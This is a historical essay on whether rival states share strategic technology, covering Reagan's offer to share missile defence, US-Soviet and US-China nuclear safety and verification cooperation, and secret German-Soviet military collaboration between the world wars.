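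Even an imperfect missile defence can undermine an enemy's ability to strike back. A system that can stop 300 warheads would make little difference to an attack with 6,000. But if its owner struck first and destroyed 95% of those warheads on the ground, only 300 would remain, and the system could stop them all. Mikhail Gorbachev told Reagan that a space-based defence would allow the United States to destroy the Soviet Union's offensive nuclear potential.

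Reagan thought sharing would remove this fear, because the technology would threaten no one if everyone had it. This is only partly true, because if both countries had imperfect shields and kept their missiles, whichever struck first might still be able to stop the other's weakened retaliation. Reagan therefore tied sharing to eliminating ballistic missiles. The shield would then guard against cheating and against other countries, and he compared it to the gas masks that people kept after governments banned poison gas.

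### The exchange at Reykjavik

Reagan described the idea of sharing missile defence to his advisers in June 1986. He would invite the Soviets to watch tests, make deployment depend on the elimination of nuclear weapons, and give them the defence once it worked, according to a note of the meeting by Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum for the Record*, 1986). Reagan offered to share the defence in a letter to Gorbachev that July, and again when they met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October.

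On the first afternoon, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Reagan said that the United States would agree at once to a treaty committing it to share the benefits of missile defence. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet Union would not build such a defence and would respond to SDI in some other way. Reagan suggested that both countries go ahead, and that the Soviets share their solution if it turned out better.

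Gorbachev said he could not take the sharing offer seriously. He said the United States would not give the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, and that handing over high technology would be a "second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

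Gorbachev's complaint had some basis, since Washington had restricted sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union for years. He repeated the comparison after the summit, using dairy plant equipment as the example, according to a document from the Reagan Library.

Reagan tried again the next morning. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records him saying that the United States had proposed a binding treaty on sharing research, and that it would share out of self-interest. At the same session, he praised the progress their aides had made overnight on nuclear fusion, the field in which the two leaders had agreed to cooperate in 1985.

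The summit broke down over limits on SDI testing, not over sharing. In the last session both men said they could eliminate all nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev wanted SDI testing confined to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused, as the State Department's *Cold War* (1986) shows. Reagan's final text would have limited testing to what the ABM Treaty permitted, but the two governments disagreed about what that was. The Soviet record, published as the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), gives this text in almost the same words. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, compared the American and Soviet records of the whole summit and found no direct contradictions.

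### What Reagan's officials thought of the promise

Reagan seems to have been sincere, but his officials either opposed the idea or had something much narrower in mind. In December 1985 his science adviser, Jay Keyworth, suggested that the two countries jointly control defences in space. The following summer, Poindexter told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* that a study by several agencies had found joint control unsuitable because the Soviets might secretly disable the system or learn enough to defeat it. The study also set criteria for other kinds of sharing, including consistency with the American policy on technology transfer that Gorbachev would complain about at Reykjavik.

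The disagreement surfaced at a White House meeting early in 1987, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. George Shultz, the secretary of state, reminded his colleagues that they were offering to share "the benefits of SDI, not the technology". He thought the world would share those benefits through the elimination of ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union might therefore have received no equipment or know-how. Weinberger remarked that the idea of sharing had always "scared the pants off some".

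Reagan went further at that meeting and proposed an international SDI that would intercept any country's missiles, with an international group to monitor the work. Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement. "Hell no!" Reagan replied. "We would press forward." Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser, warned that the Soviets would try to fill the group with people they could influence.

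Frank Carlucci, who had succeeded Poindexter as national security adviser, described how such a system might work. An international body would control sensors and interceptors in space, which would fire at every ballistic missile but not at peaceful launches. The body could check the system with test launches, and each country would keep control of its own ground-based defences. The main difficulty, according to Carlucci's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Carlucci)*, was that the Soviets would probably need access to the system's computer programming to know that the Americans had not rigged it. That access would help them work out how to defeat the system, and could also show them how well American satellites detected launches. The shield's separability was low because the Soviets could not have checked it without studying its most sensitive part.

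The military also resisted the elimination of ballistic missiles, which was Reagan's condition for sharing. *Power and Peril in Reagan’s Last Cold War Chapter* (Wilson, 2025) describes records the State Department released in August 2025. The head of the army told Reagan that strengthening ground forces in time would cost an estimated $180 billion. In April 1987 the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that giving up ballistic missiles by 1996 would mean either more risk or higher costs for the United States. Carlucci advised Reagan not to take the analysis further unless the Soviets moved towards the idea.

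### Why Gorbachev had little reason to believe it

Reagan asked Gorbachev to accept American testing immediately and wait years for the benefits. In the account Reagan gave after the summit, reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, the Soviets would observe the tests, both sides would eliminate their offensive missiles, and they would share the defence only after that. By then the Soviet Union would have given up much of its power to punish the United States for breaking its promise.

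Reagan would also have left office long before then. A treaty could have legally bound his successors, but a later president might have withdrawn from it or argued, as Shultz did, that "benefits" did not mean technology. Congress might have objected too. Walter Mondale, Reagan's opponent in the 1984 election, had attacked the plan to give the Soviets such advanced technology.

Gorbachev could not know what a future American government would do, so he judged Reagan's promise by what the current one allowed its companies to sell. This was reasonable, because a country that withholds ordinary machinery from a rival is unlikely to give it a missile shield unless the shield is useless or the rivalry has ended. Georgy Arbatov, one of Gorbachev's advisers, told the American negotiators that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust".

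Savranskaya and Blanton think that if Gorbachev had accepted the offer, the United States would have come under pressure to honour it, with the public in favour of the deal and much of the military and foreign policy establishment against it. But Gorbachev would also have approved the programme he most wanted to restrain, in return for a promise he could not enforce. Reagan told his advisers that he wanted the sharing agreement in advance so that it would be clear the Soviets had agreed to let SDI go forward.

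Reagan could have made the promise more credible by sharing something immediately, for example by bringing Soviet engineers into the research. That would have given Gorbachev evidence before he made any large concession, but it would also have exposed the secrets that Reagan's officials most wanted to protect.

### Joint warning projects after the Cold War

In January 1992, soon after the Soviet collapse, Russian President Boris Yeltsin proposed a global missile defence that would combine SDI with Russian technology. In June, he and President George H. W. Bush agreed to explore a Global Protection System against limited missile attacks, including a joint early-warning centre and cooperation on defensive technology. Senior officials held talks in Moscow and Washington that year, but the two countries never began building the system. The Clinton administration let the talks lapse in 1993, preferring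 to keep the ABM Treaty and concentrate on defences against shorter-range missiles.

A smaller project, the Russian-American Observation Satellites programme (RAMOS), also began in 1992 and lasted longer. It called for two satellites that would watch the same missile launches in infrared light from different angles to build a three-dimensional picture. The two countries would have designed and run an experiment together on technology useful for missile warning and defence. In 1999 the Pentagon tried to drop the satellites, but supporters in Congress kept the project going. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2004, before either satellite had flown, after costs had risen and the two governments had struggled to conclude the agreement needed for the work.

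In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would share information about missile and space launches to reduce the risk of either country mistaking a harmless launch for an attack. In 1995, Russian radar operators had detected a Norwegian research rocket and raised an alarm that reached Yeltsin. A similar arrangement had worked on a small scale around New Year 2000, when Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado in case the millennium computer bug caused false warnings.

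The centre required only minimal pooling. Each country would share processed data, such as a missile's type and launch time, but keep its raw sensor data. The centre never opened. The governments could not agree on who would be liable for accidents or whether Russia could tax American equipment, and relations worsened after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

Changes of government, cost and legal disputes stopped these projects, so their failure does not show that either side thought the technology too valuable to share. It is also doubtful whether Russia counted as a rival for much of the period. The failures suggest that cooperation on projects close to strategic technology needs strong backing from leaders to survive ordinary obstacles. The space station survived similar obstacles because both countries depended on it, whereas each could manage without a shared warning centre.

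### Whether there was anything to share

Reagan's offer may have failed because he had nothing to give. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, wrote that the programme had few if any technical accomplishments by 1986. Weinberger was more hopeful. *Memorandum From the President's Acting Assistant for National Security Affairs (Keel)* reports that late that year he wanted to prepare for a first deployment in 1993, but this was still only a plan.

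Gorbachev heard conflicting advice. His scientists told him that the Soviet Union could defeat missile defences cheaply with decoys and extra warheads. Yonas's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* describes much more alarming reports from the Soviet military and arms industry, who said the country was four to five years behind in research on space-based defences. Shultz told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had been convinced the Americans already had a successful technology. Some of the alarm may have come from arms makers who wanted money for their own projects. But both leaders expected so much of SDI that they gave up an agreement on nuclear weapons over it.

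Reagan's offer is weaker evidence that a leading country will share a decisive technology because no working shield existed. Reagan could be generous because he did not yet have to hand anything over, and a president with a working shield would have faced much stronger opposition at home.

Reagan's officials objected to his offer to share missile defence because they worried about what the Soviets would learn from a working system. Gorbachev doubted that the United States would ever give him one. A successful test would have strengthened both objections. In theories of relative gains, the country that is ahead usually has the most reason to refuse to share. In this case the leader of the country that was ahead made the offer, and Gorbachev turned it down because he did not expect the American government to keep its word.

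## Nuclear safety and verification technology shared between enemies

The Baruch Plan and Reagan's offer to share missile defence failed, but the United States has told rivals how to make their nuclear weapons harder to misuse, and has worked with them to measure nuclear tests and guard bomb material. Self-interest explains much of this cooperation, because a missile fired by a rogue Soviet officer or a bomb made from stolen plutonium could kill as many Americans as a deliberate attack.

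### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm without the right code, so it is of little immediate use to a thief or a disobedient officer.

The United States developed permissive action links (PALs) for its own weapons, many of which it kept at allied bases in Europe. In 1960 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, whether such locks would be useful, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. Committee members then inspected the bases and recommended electronic devices. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision that June to buy the devices for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those of American forces.

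Kennedy's officials also wanted the Soviet Union to lock its nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described permissive action links (PALs) in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would learn of them. He explained the principle but gave away no codes, circuits or hardware.

Soviet engineers needed only the principle of the permissive action link (PAL) to design their own. The first PALs were little more than combination locks that interrupted the arming of a weapon, and the engineers knew how their own warheads armed. The United States risked little by sharing the principle, since knowing that a weapon has a lock does not help anyone open it. Designers buried later PALs deep inside the warhead and made some of them disable the weapon after several wrong codes, so an engineer could not fully explain such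 a lock without explaining part of the bomb.

The Soviet Union fitted locks to its weapons, but it is unclear how much the American disclosure contributed, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop commanders from firing without permission. Disclosure in a speech also barely counts as pooling, since the two governments had no agreement and built nothing together.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

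American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked side by side in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were observing the limit. But the United States had not ratified the treaty, and its officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately.

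The United States estimated the yield of Soviet tests, meaning the energy they released, from seismic waves recorded abroad. The strength of those waves depends on the rock as well as the bomb. Hot rock beneath the American test site in Nevada weakens them, but the rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, does not. A formula based on Nevada therefore overestimates the yield of Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the example of a 1965 American test in Alaska with an announced yield of 80 kilotons, for which the Nevada formula gave 300. The United States corrected for only about half of this bias, and from 1981 it accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

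Random error made the argument worse. Officials credited seismic estimates with an accuracy of a factor of two, so that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a government planning to cheat could not count on a favourable error. As van der Vink and Paine point out, a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of looking like 150 or below. Combining different types of seismic wave would also have narrowed the error. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor K, then together they are accurate to within

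F = K^(1/√Z)

Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two would therefore give a combined factor of about 1.5.

Reagan preferred to measure tests on site with CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and electronics at the surface record how fast it shortens. Engineers then calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The administration claimed CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but for a test near the limit, a one-metre error in measuring the distance between the cable and the bomb could change the result by 50 kilotons.

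In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to test their methods of measuring nuclear explosions on each other's territory. They set off one bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and scientists from both countries measured each explosion on site. This put foreign instruments within metres of a live nuclear weapon. Cables that close can pick up electrical signals that hint at how a bomb works, so the experiment included precautions against spying. A list of American records in the National Archives mentions the design of an "anti-intrusive device".

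The Nevada result embarrassed the American hosts, because CORRTEX reportedly put their test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The test was not necessarily a violation, since the excess was well within the method's margin of error. The Soviet news agency TASS noted that Soviet seismic instruments, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, gave 140 kilotons. For the Soviet test, Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves recorded by distant instruments, very close to the cable measurements on site.

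The White House, by contrast, called CORRTEX effective on the day of the second test and said that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The governments negotiated new verification rules that allowed on-site measurement, and in September 1990 the Senate unanimously approved the treaty.

The United States probably had motives other than fear of Soviet cheating. CORRTEX needs a hole beside a known test, so it cannot detect secret tests or monitor a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who wanted to keep testing favoured it because of this limitation, expecting a long debate over the 150-kiloton limit to delay a ban. Both men worked for organisations that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so they had a stake in seismic monitoring, the rival method. But Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a test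 ban, described the same strategy in 1988.

The two governments designed and ran the experiment together, pooling a method of measuring bombs while telling each other as little as possible about the bombs themselves. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists.

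### The laboratories after the Soviet collapse

Those acquaintances became useful when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. American officials worried about unpaid guards, unemployed weapons scientists and poorly protected plutonium. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited his Russian counterparts in 1992, and their laboratories began to work together directly. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the Americans treated the Russians as peers because the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States.

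The laboratories began with basic science and the protection of nuclear materials. In an interview published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), participants recalled that both governments were at first reluctant to let weapons engineers discuss the safety of actual warheads, and that trust grew over five to seven years. From 1993 the two sides planned workshops on safety and security as a stopgap while officials negotiated a more formal arrangement. In December 1994 they signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which allowed them to exchange technical information on keeping warheads safe. Its committees decided everything by consensus, so either side could block a topic.

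A further protocol in June 1996 covered materials, computation, experiments, weapon safety and the monitoring of a test ban. According to slides reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), scientists working under the protocol could discuss only unclassified topics and had to avoid direct applications to warheads. They could study how metals behave under extreme pressure, which matters a great deal to weapon designers, but could not discuss any particular weapon.

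Scientists also looked for ways to check a warhead without learning its design. In 1989 an American team took a portable detector aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and measured radiation from a missile in its launch tube. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports that the readings revealed uranium-235 and plutonium-239 but no detailed information about the design. American and Russian weapons laboratories later developed similar equipment to monitor the dismantling of warheads. SIPRI's *Russian and US Technology Development* describes an American system whose computer was built without permanent memory so that it could not store classified readings.

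The United States also paid for better protection of Russian warheads. That work ended in 2013, when the two countries replaced their old agreement with a narrower one. The American statement, carried in Scoop's *New Legal Framework for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, said Russia would take full responsibility for protecting its warheads. Most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security stopped after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. By then Russia could afford to guard its own stockpile and disliked giving Americans access to sensitive sites.

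As with the space station, it is doubtful that Russia was a rival when this cooperation was closest.

### China and the Cox Report

China is a better test, because it was a rising power that many American officials already distrusted. It had also asked much earlier. In 1982 Harold Agnew, who had studied PALs for Congress and later directed Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. The Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This was a weak reason, because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to build them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

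Chinese weapons scientists toured the three American weapons laboratories in February 1994. They also asked to see the Nevada test site, since Americans had visited Lop Nur again in 1990, but the Energy Department refused. That October Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the centre of the Chinese weapons programme. The Americans concluded that the Chinese relied on careful handling to keep their warheads safe. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that make such an accident unlikely.

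Hecker's Chinese hosts wanted to work on shock waves, lasers and computational physics, and were particularly interested in weapon safety, which he recommended including. But many officials in Washington feared espionage and suspected China of helping the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department limited the exchanges to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material, under a committee drawn from six agencies. The laboratories could discuss how to guard and account for nuclear material, verify agreements and control exports, along with energy and the environment, but not the physics and weapon safety that interested the Chinese designers most.

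The programme's main achievement was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where American and Chinese specialists showed officials how to combine locks, sensors and accounting in one system. The programme ended within a year.

A House committee led by Christopher Cox had been investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October 1998 it began investigating the weapons laboratories too. Three years earlier, a Chinese informant had given the CIA documents showing that China had details of the W88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. In January 1999 the committee produced a classified report, usually called the Cox Report, which concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. Newspapers were reporting the story by March.

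A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that the secrets had probably sped up its work. The panel thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones, and found no sign that they had yet changed the missiles China deployed. It also urged the government to study the value of the laboratory contacts instead of just ending them. Hecker, who helped create the programme and so is not neutral, says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. American agencies discouraged further contact anyway, and the Chinese government broke it off.

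An attempt to revive cooperation between the United States and China failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's weapons research, wanted the Americans to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Specialists from the American laboratories continued to work with Chinese civilian institutes. They helped to secure radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and the two countries opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016. Chinese weapons scientists took part mainly through universities. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes one such programme at Stanford. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that held unofficial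 talks at the centre in July 2026, strategic competition had by then derailed official work on nuclear security.

### Why some technology is easier to share

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers an explanation for this uneven record in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Rivals can share simple safety technology through a speech or an article, because the receiving country needs to know only that it works and roughly how. Complex technology also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Teaching it requires long, close contact, during which the helping country may accidentally reveal secrets about its weapons and the country receiving help has to reveal weaknesses in its own. Ding argues that rivals will take these risks only if their scientists have already built trust by working together.

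The early PALs fit his theory, since the United States disclosed them with almost no contact. The cooperation with Russia also fits, because scientists moved from the 1988 experiment to basic research and then to warhead safety. But Russia also became poorer, weaker and friendlier during those years. Trust between scientists may have opened the way to more sensitive work, or both may have followed from the end of the Cold War.

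The outcome of the Chinese case fits the pattern, because the exchanges ended before they reached weapon safety. Distrust between scientists does not easily explain this, since some had known each other since the 1970s and the Chinese showed the Americans sites that no outsiders had seen. The objections came mostly from officials and members of Congress. Trust between laboratories therefore seems to help only if governments share it or leave the scientists alone, and the Cox Report shows how quickly a spy scandal can undo it.

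The United States has also refused to share simple technology. In 1979 it proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, to help monitor a test ban. The station would have revealed a good deal about Soviet weapons without revealing anything about American ones. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but by then its troops had entered Afghanistan, and the United States withdrew the offer because its new export controls covered the equipment. Van der Vink and Paine see the withdrawal as part of a wider reluctance to collect data that would make a ban easier to verify.

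The US refusal to share PALs with China is more ambiguous. If the Chinese wanted only the principle, the United States withheld something it had described publicly twenty years earlier, which would suggest that simplicity makes a transfer easier but doesn't make a government willing to share. If they wanted modern locks, they were requesting complex technology before the two sides had built much trust, and Ding's theory would predict a refusal.

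### Whether safer weapons are more usable

Fear led rivals to share technology even in nuclear weapons, the most strategic field, but they shared only safety and measurement technology and kept their weapon designs secret. The strong form of the claim still holds, because neither side expected a lock or a yield measurement to shift the balance between them. Closeness to weapons did not in itself prevent cooperation, however, although the history of laser fusion might suggest that it does. It mattered more whether the partners could work on the safety device or instrument without revealing the bomb's design.

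Russia may have gone further with China than the United States did. Hecker found Russian sources showing that the two countries' weapons laboratories had cooperated since the early 1990s, mostly on science relevant to weapons, with little mention of safety. In 1993, a Russian team went to Mianyang to calibrate pressure sensors useful in weapons research. The cooperation was still under way in 2020. However, Moscow and Beijing had largely settled their quarrel before it began, and the sources do not show that they designed a warhead together.

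Critics of sharing safety technology doubt that it can be separated from military strength. A government that worries about accidents or theft may store its warheads away from its missiles, as China long did. Locks and safer explosives remove one reason for that caution, so the government may mount the warheads on its missiles and keep them ready to fire. Permissive action links, a type of coded lock, similarly let the United States leave weapons near the front line in Europe with less fear of losing control of them.

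China's last nuclear tests show that weapon safety and strength can be closely connected. In 1994 Hecker's hosts told him that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. According to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, whom Hecker cites, China carried out one during that visit, and it demonstrated principles for advanced warheads that would later allow one missile to carry several. A test in July 1996 demonstrated the less sensitive explosives. American advice on safety might have helped China improve both the safety and the strength of its weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) raises the same worry about AI. Bucknall and colleagues cite the nuclear verification work as a precedent for AI.

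The objection carries less weight when a rival will keep its weapons ready regardless of what others share with it. The Soviet Union had missiles on alert with or without PALs, so the locks could reduce the danger without changing its plans. Refusing to help China did not keep its arsenal small either. It has grown to perhaps 600 warheads, and Hecker describes the force as becoming more flexible and ready. Sharing is riskiest when fear of an accident is one of the few things stopping a government from putting its weapons on alert.

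## Weapons developed with a rival or former enemy

The United States shared locks and measuring instruments with its nuclear rivals, but not its weapon designs. Germany and the Soviet Union went much further between the world wars, and their cooperation comes closest to refuting the claim that rivals never develop important weapons together. From the mid-1920s until 1933, they secretly trained pilots and tank crews, tested new aircraft and tanks, and experimented with poison gas at bases inside the Soviet Union. They went to war with each other in 1941.

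### Why the two armies needed each other

In the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, the victors of the First World War cut the German army to 100,000 men and forbade Germany to make military aircraft, tanks, submarines or chemical weapons. Allied inspectors toured German factories to enforce the ban. Helm Speidel, a staff officer who worked on Germany's secret air programme from 1927, recalled in his article *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* (1953) that the army wanted above all to avoid becoming a police force that had lost touch with modern war.

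The Soviet Union was free to arm, but civil war had wrecked its industry, and it lacked engineers, machine tools and trained officers. Leon Trotsky, who ran the Red Army, looked to Germany for all three.

Germany and the Soviet Union also wanted to overturn the postwar order, and especially to destroy Poland, which held land that each had lost. Ian Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* quotes a secret letter of August 1920 in which Hans von Seeckt, the German army's commander, told his senior officers that Poland "must and will be wiped off the map". At the joint bases, German and Soviet students later dressed the dummies on their shooting ranges in Polish uniforms.

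Neither Germany nor the Soviet Union could easily find the same help elsewhere. German companies did some forbidden work in neutral countries, such as designing submarines in the Netherlands, but nobody could train fighter pilots or spray gas from aircraft there without attracting attention. The Western powers had sent troops against the Soviet government during the civil war and were unlikely to train its officers.

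Germany and Soviet Russia restored normal relations at Rapallo, in Italy, in April 1922. The German army first paid companies to make banned weapons in Soviet factories, including a large aircraft plant run by Junkers near Moscow. Most of these ventures failed in the poverty that followed the civil war. In December 1926, after heavy losses, the owner of Junkers leaked details to members of the German parliament, and the *Manchester Guardian* published the story. The scandal brought down the German government, but the Allies did nothing in response and withdrew their inspectors a month later. After a pause, the two armies expanded their cooperation, mainly at shared bases.

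### Lipetsk, Kama and Tomka

The air base at Lipetsk, about 400 kilometres south of Moscow, was the largest of the three. German staff began building it in 1924 and started training pilots the next year. It passed as the fourth squadron of a Soviet air unit. Speidel put its running costs at two million marks a year, a fifth of the army's secret air budget. The first aircraft, about 100 Dutch Fokker fighters, were bought with money from a fund that Germans had raised to resist the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923.

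By Speidel's count, Lipetsk trained about 120 German fighter pilots and 100 observers, the officers who scouted and directed artillery from the air. Johnson's earlier War on the Rocks article, *Sowing the Wind*, gave a total of nearly 1,000 Germans who passed through, including mechanics and engineers.

Lipetsk was also a testing ground. Engineers could fly a new aircraft in Germany, but they could not arm it there without revealing its purpose, so they tested guns, bombs and bombsights in the air at Lipetsk. After the 1931 trials, the German army chose six aircraft as its standard types: two fighters, two short-range scouts and two long-range scouts that could also serve as light bombers.

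The Germans worked hard to keep all this secret. Officers formally left the army before travelling and used passports with false names and occupations. Officers also sailed some of the bombs across the Baltic in small boats. When pilots died in crashes, their coffins went home in crates labelled as machine parts.

The tank school, known as Kama, was at Kazan on the Volga. Its courses ran from 1929 to 1933 and taught more than 200 German and Soviet students to drive, command and maintain tanks. Krupp, Rheinmetall and Daimler sent prototypes there, which were called tractors to disguise them. The companies also sent engineers, who sometimes worked beside Soviet colleagues.

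Work on poison gas began at a site on the edge of Moscow under an August 1926 contract. German chemists, working under the cover of a farm products company, tested ways of spraying gas from aircraft and studied the carpet bombing of cities. Some of the tests were too inaccurate to run so close to Moscow, so the work moved to a larger site near Saratov, code-named Tomka, where the two sides developed tactics and equipment together.

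Germany and the Soviet Union pooled technology more deeply than the partners in the International Space Station, who mostly kept their manufacturing know-how to themselves. Joint design was still the exception. German companies had designed most of the aircraft and tanks before the machines arrived, and the Soviets mainly provided land, labour and secrecy in return for access to them.

### What each side gained and held back

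Speidel thought the exchange very one-sided. Soviet generals attended the German army's disguised staff courses in Berlin and received its manuals, tactical studies and even its plans for secret rearmament. Soviet pilots flew the German prototypes. In return, German officers could watch Soviet manoeuvres but never joined the equivalent staff exercises. The Soviets agreed to a mock combat between German and Soviet fighters, then postponed and cancelled it. They also put on a large display of their own aircraft near Moscow, but Speidel judged most of the equipment obsolete.

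Soviet officials were just as suspicious. In *Grosstraktor Amphibious Trials* (2020), published by Tank Archives, a website that translates Soviet military documents, a Soviet observer at Kazan complains that the Germans started a tank's flotation test an hour before the agreed time. He suspected them of rehearsing what they would show him. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviets stole blueprints when they were dissatisfied with what the Germans gave them at Lipetsk.

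Speidel wrote from memory, since the army had destroyed most of the records, and he knew the air programme much better than the others. Johnson, who used Soviet as well as German archives, describes more Soviet influence on the Germans. The Germans took an interest in Soviet paratroopers and dive bombers, and borrowed the three-man turret of the Soviet T-28 tank, which let a crew fire faster and left the commander freer to direct the tank.

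The Soviet gains in tank design are well documented. The Red Army's head of mechanisation listed features taken from the German machines at Kama, including welded hulls, gun sights and the T-28's suspension. Tank Archives (2019) also traces that suspension almost entirely to a Krupp prototype. German companies equipped Soviet factories as well. Soviet tank production rose from 26 in 1928 to 3,121 in 1932, and Johnson attributes part of this increase to German help. Much of the rest did not depend on Germany, since the two main Soviet tanks of the early 1930s followed British and American designs.

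By 1931, German scientists and engineers were managing about half of Soviet chemical weapons production. But the German army concluded from the experiments that gas did not suit the fast-moving warfare it was planning.

### From the closure of the bases to the invasion

Hitler came to power in January 1933 and ordered the army to end the cooperation that summer. He hated communism, and he planned to rearm at home, so Germany would soon no longer need hidden bases. Many officers wanted to keep them longer. The German ambassador in Moscow later blamed the Soviets for the break, but Speidel, whom the army sent to close Lipetsk, said the order came from Hitler. The Germans took their newest aircraft home. The Soviet air force kept the buildings and about 50 worn-out Fokkers, and the Red Army used what the Germans left at Kazan to set up a tank school.

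Soviet envoys offered several times between 1934 and 1938 to renew the partnership with Germany. It resumed after the two governments signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939 and divided Poland. Germany promised machine tools, weapons and warships, and the Soviet Union promised a million tons of grain and nearly as much oil. The Soviets also let the German navy open a base near Murmansk. Most of this was barter rather than joint development, though German officers again advised the Soviets on technical matters. In 1940 Germany delivered an unfinished cruiser, the *Lützow*, and sent engineers to Leningrad to help complete it. The Soviets used its guns in 1941 against German troops advancing on the city.

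On 22 June 1941, about three million German and allied soldiers invaded the Soviet Union. Some of their commanders and instructors had trained at Lipetsk or Kazan, and War on the Rocks traces the four main early German tanks, Panzers I to IV, to designs tested at Kazan. The Red Army's tanks also drew partly on those trials. Johnson thinks Kama, the tank school at Kazan, helped shape even the T-34, the main Soviet tank of the war.

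How much the bases contributed to Hitler's conquests is disputed. University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance*, an account of Johnson's research, calls the partnership essential to Germany's rapid rearmament. Realnoe Vremya's *Main Wehrmacht's tank became bogged down near Kazan* rejects the popular saying that the Nazi sword was forged in the USSR. The evidence supports a more modest version of Johnson's case. A hundred or so fighter pilots were a tiny part of the air force that Germany took to war, and the aircraft chosen in 1931 were out of date by 1939. But Germany began open rearmament with instructors, tested designs and training manuals that would have taken years to produce from nothing.

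### Whether Germany and the Soviet Union were rivals

The weapons were clearly strategic, so the case's relevance depends on whether the partners were rivals when they agreed to work together. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Origins of World War II* (2022), a review of Johnson's book on the partnership, treats them as rivals and describes leaders on both sides preparing for war against each other while they cooperated.

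That is true of the later 1930s, but less clear for the years when the armies set up the bases. The two countries had fought each other until 1918, and their governments had little in common. In 1923 Soviet leaders sent money and advisers for a communist rising in Germany, while the German army was suppressing communists at home and negotiating with Moscow about weapons. Soviet doctrine also held that a struggle with the capitalist world was inevitable. But in the 1920s the German army planned for war with Poland and France, and Seeckt ordered his officers to stay friendly towards the Soviets. Poland lay between the two countries, and neither was strong enough to attack the other.

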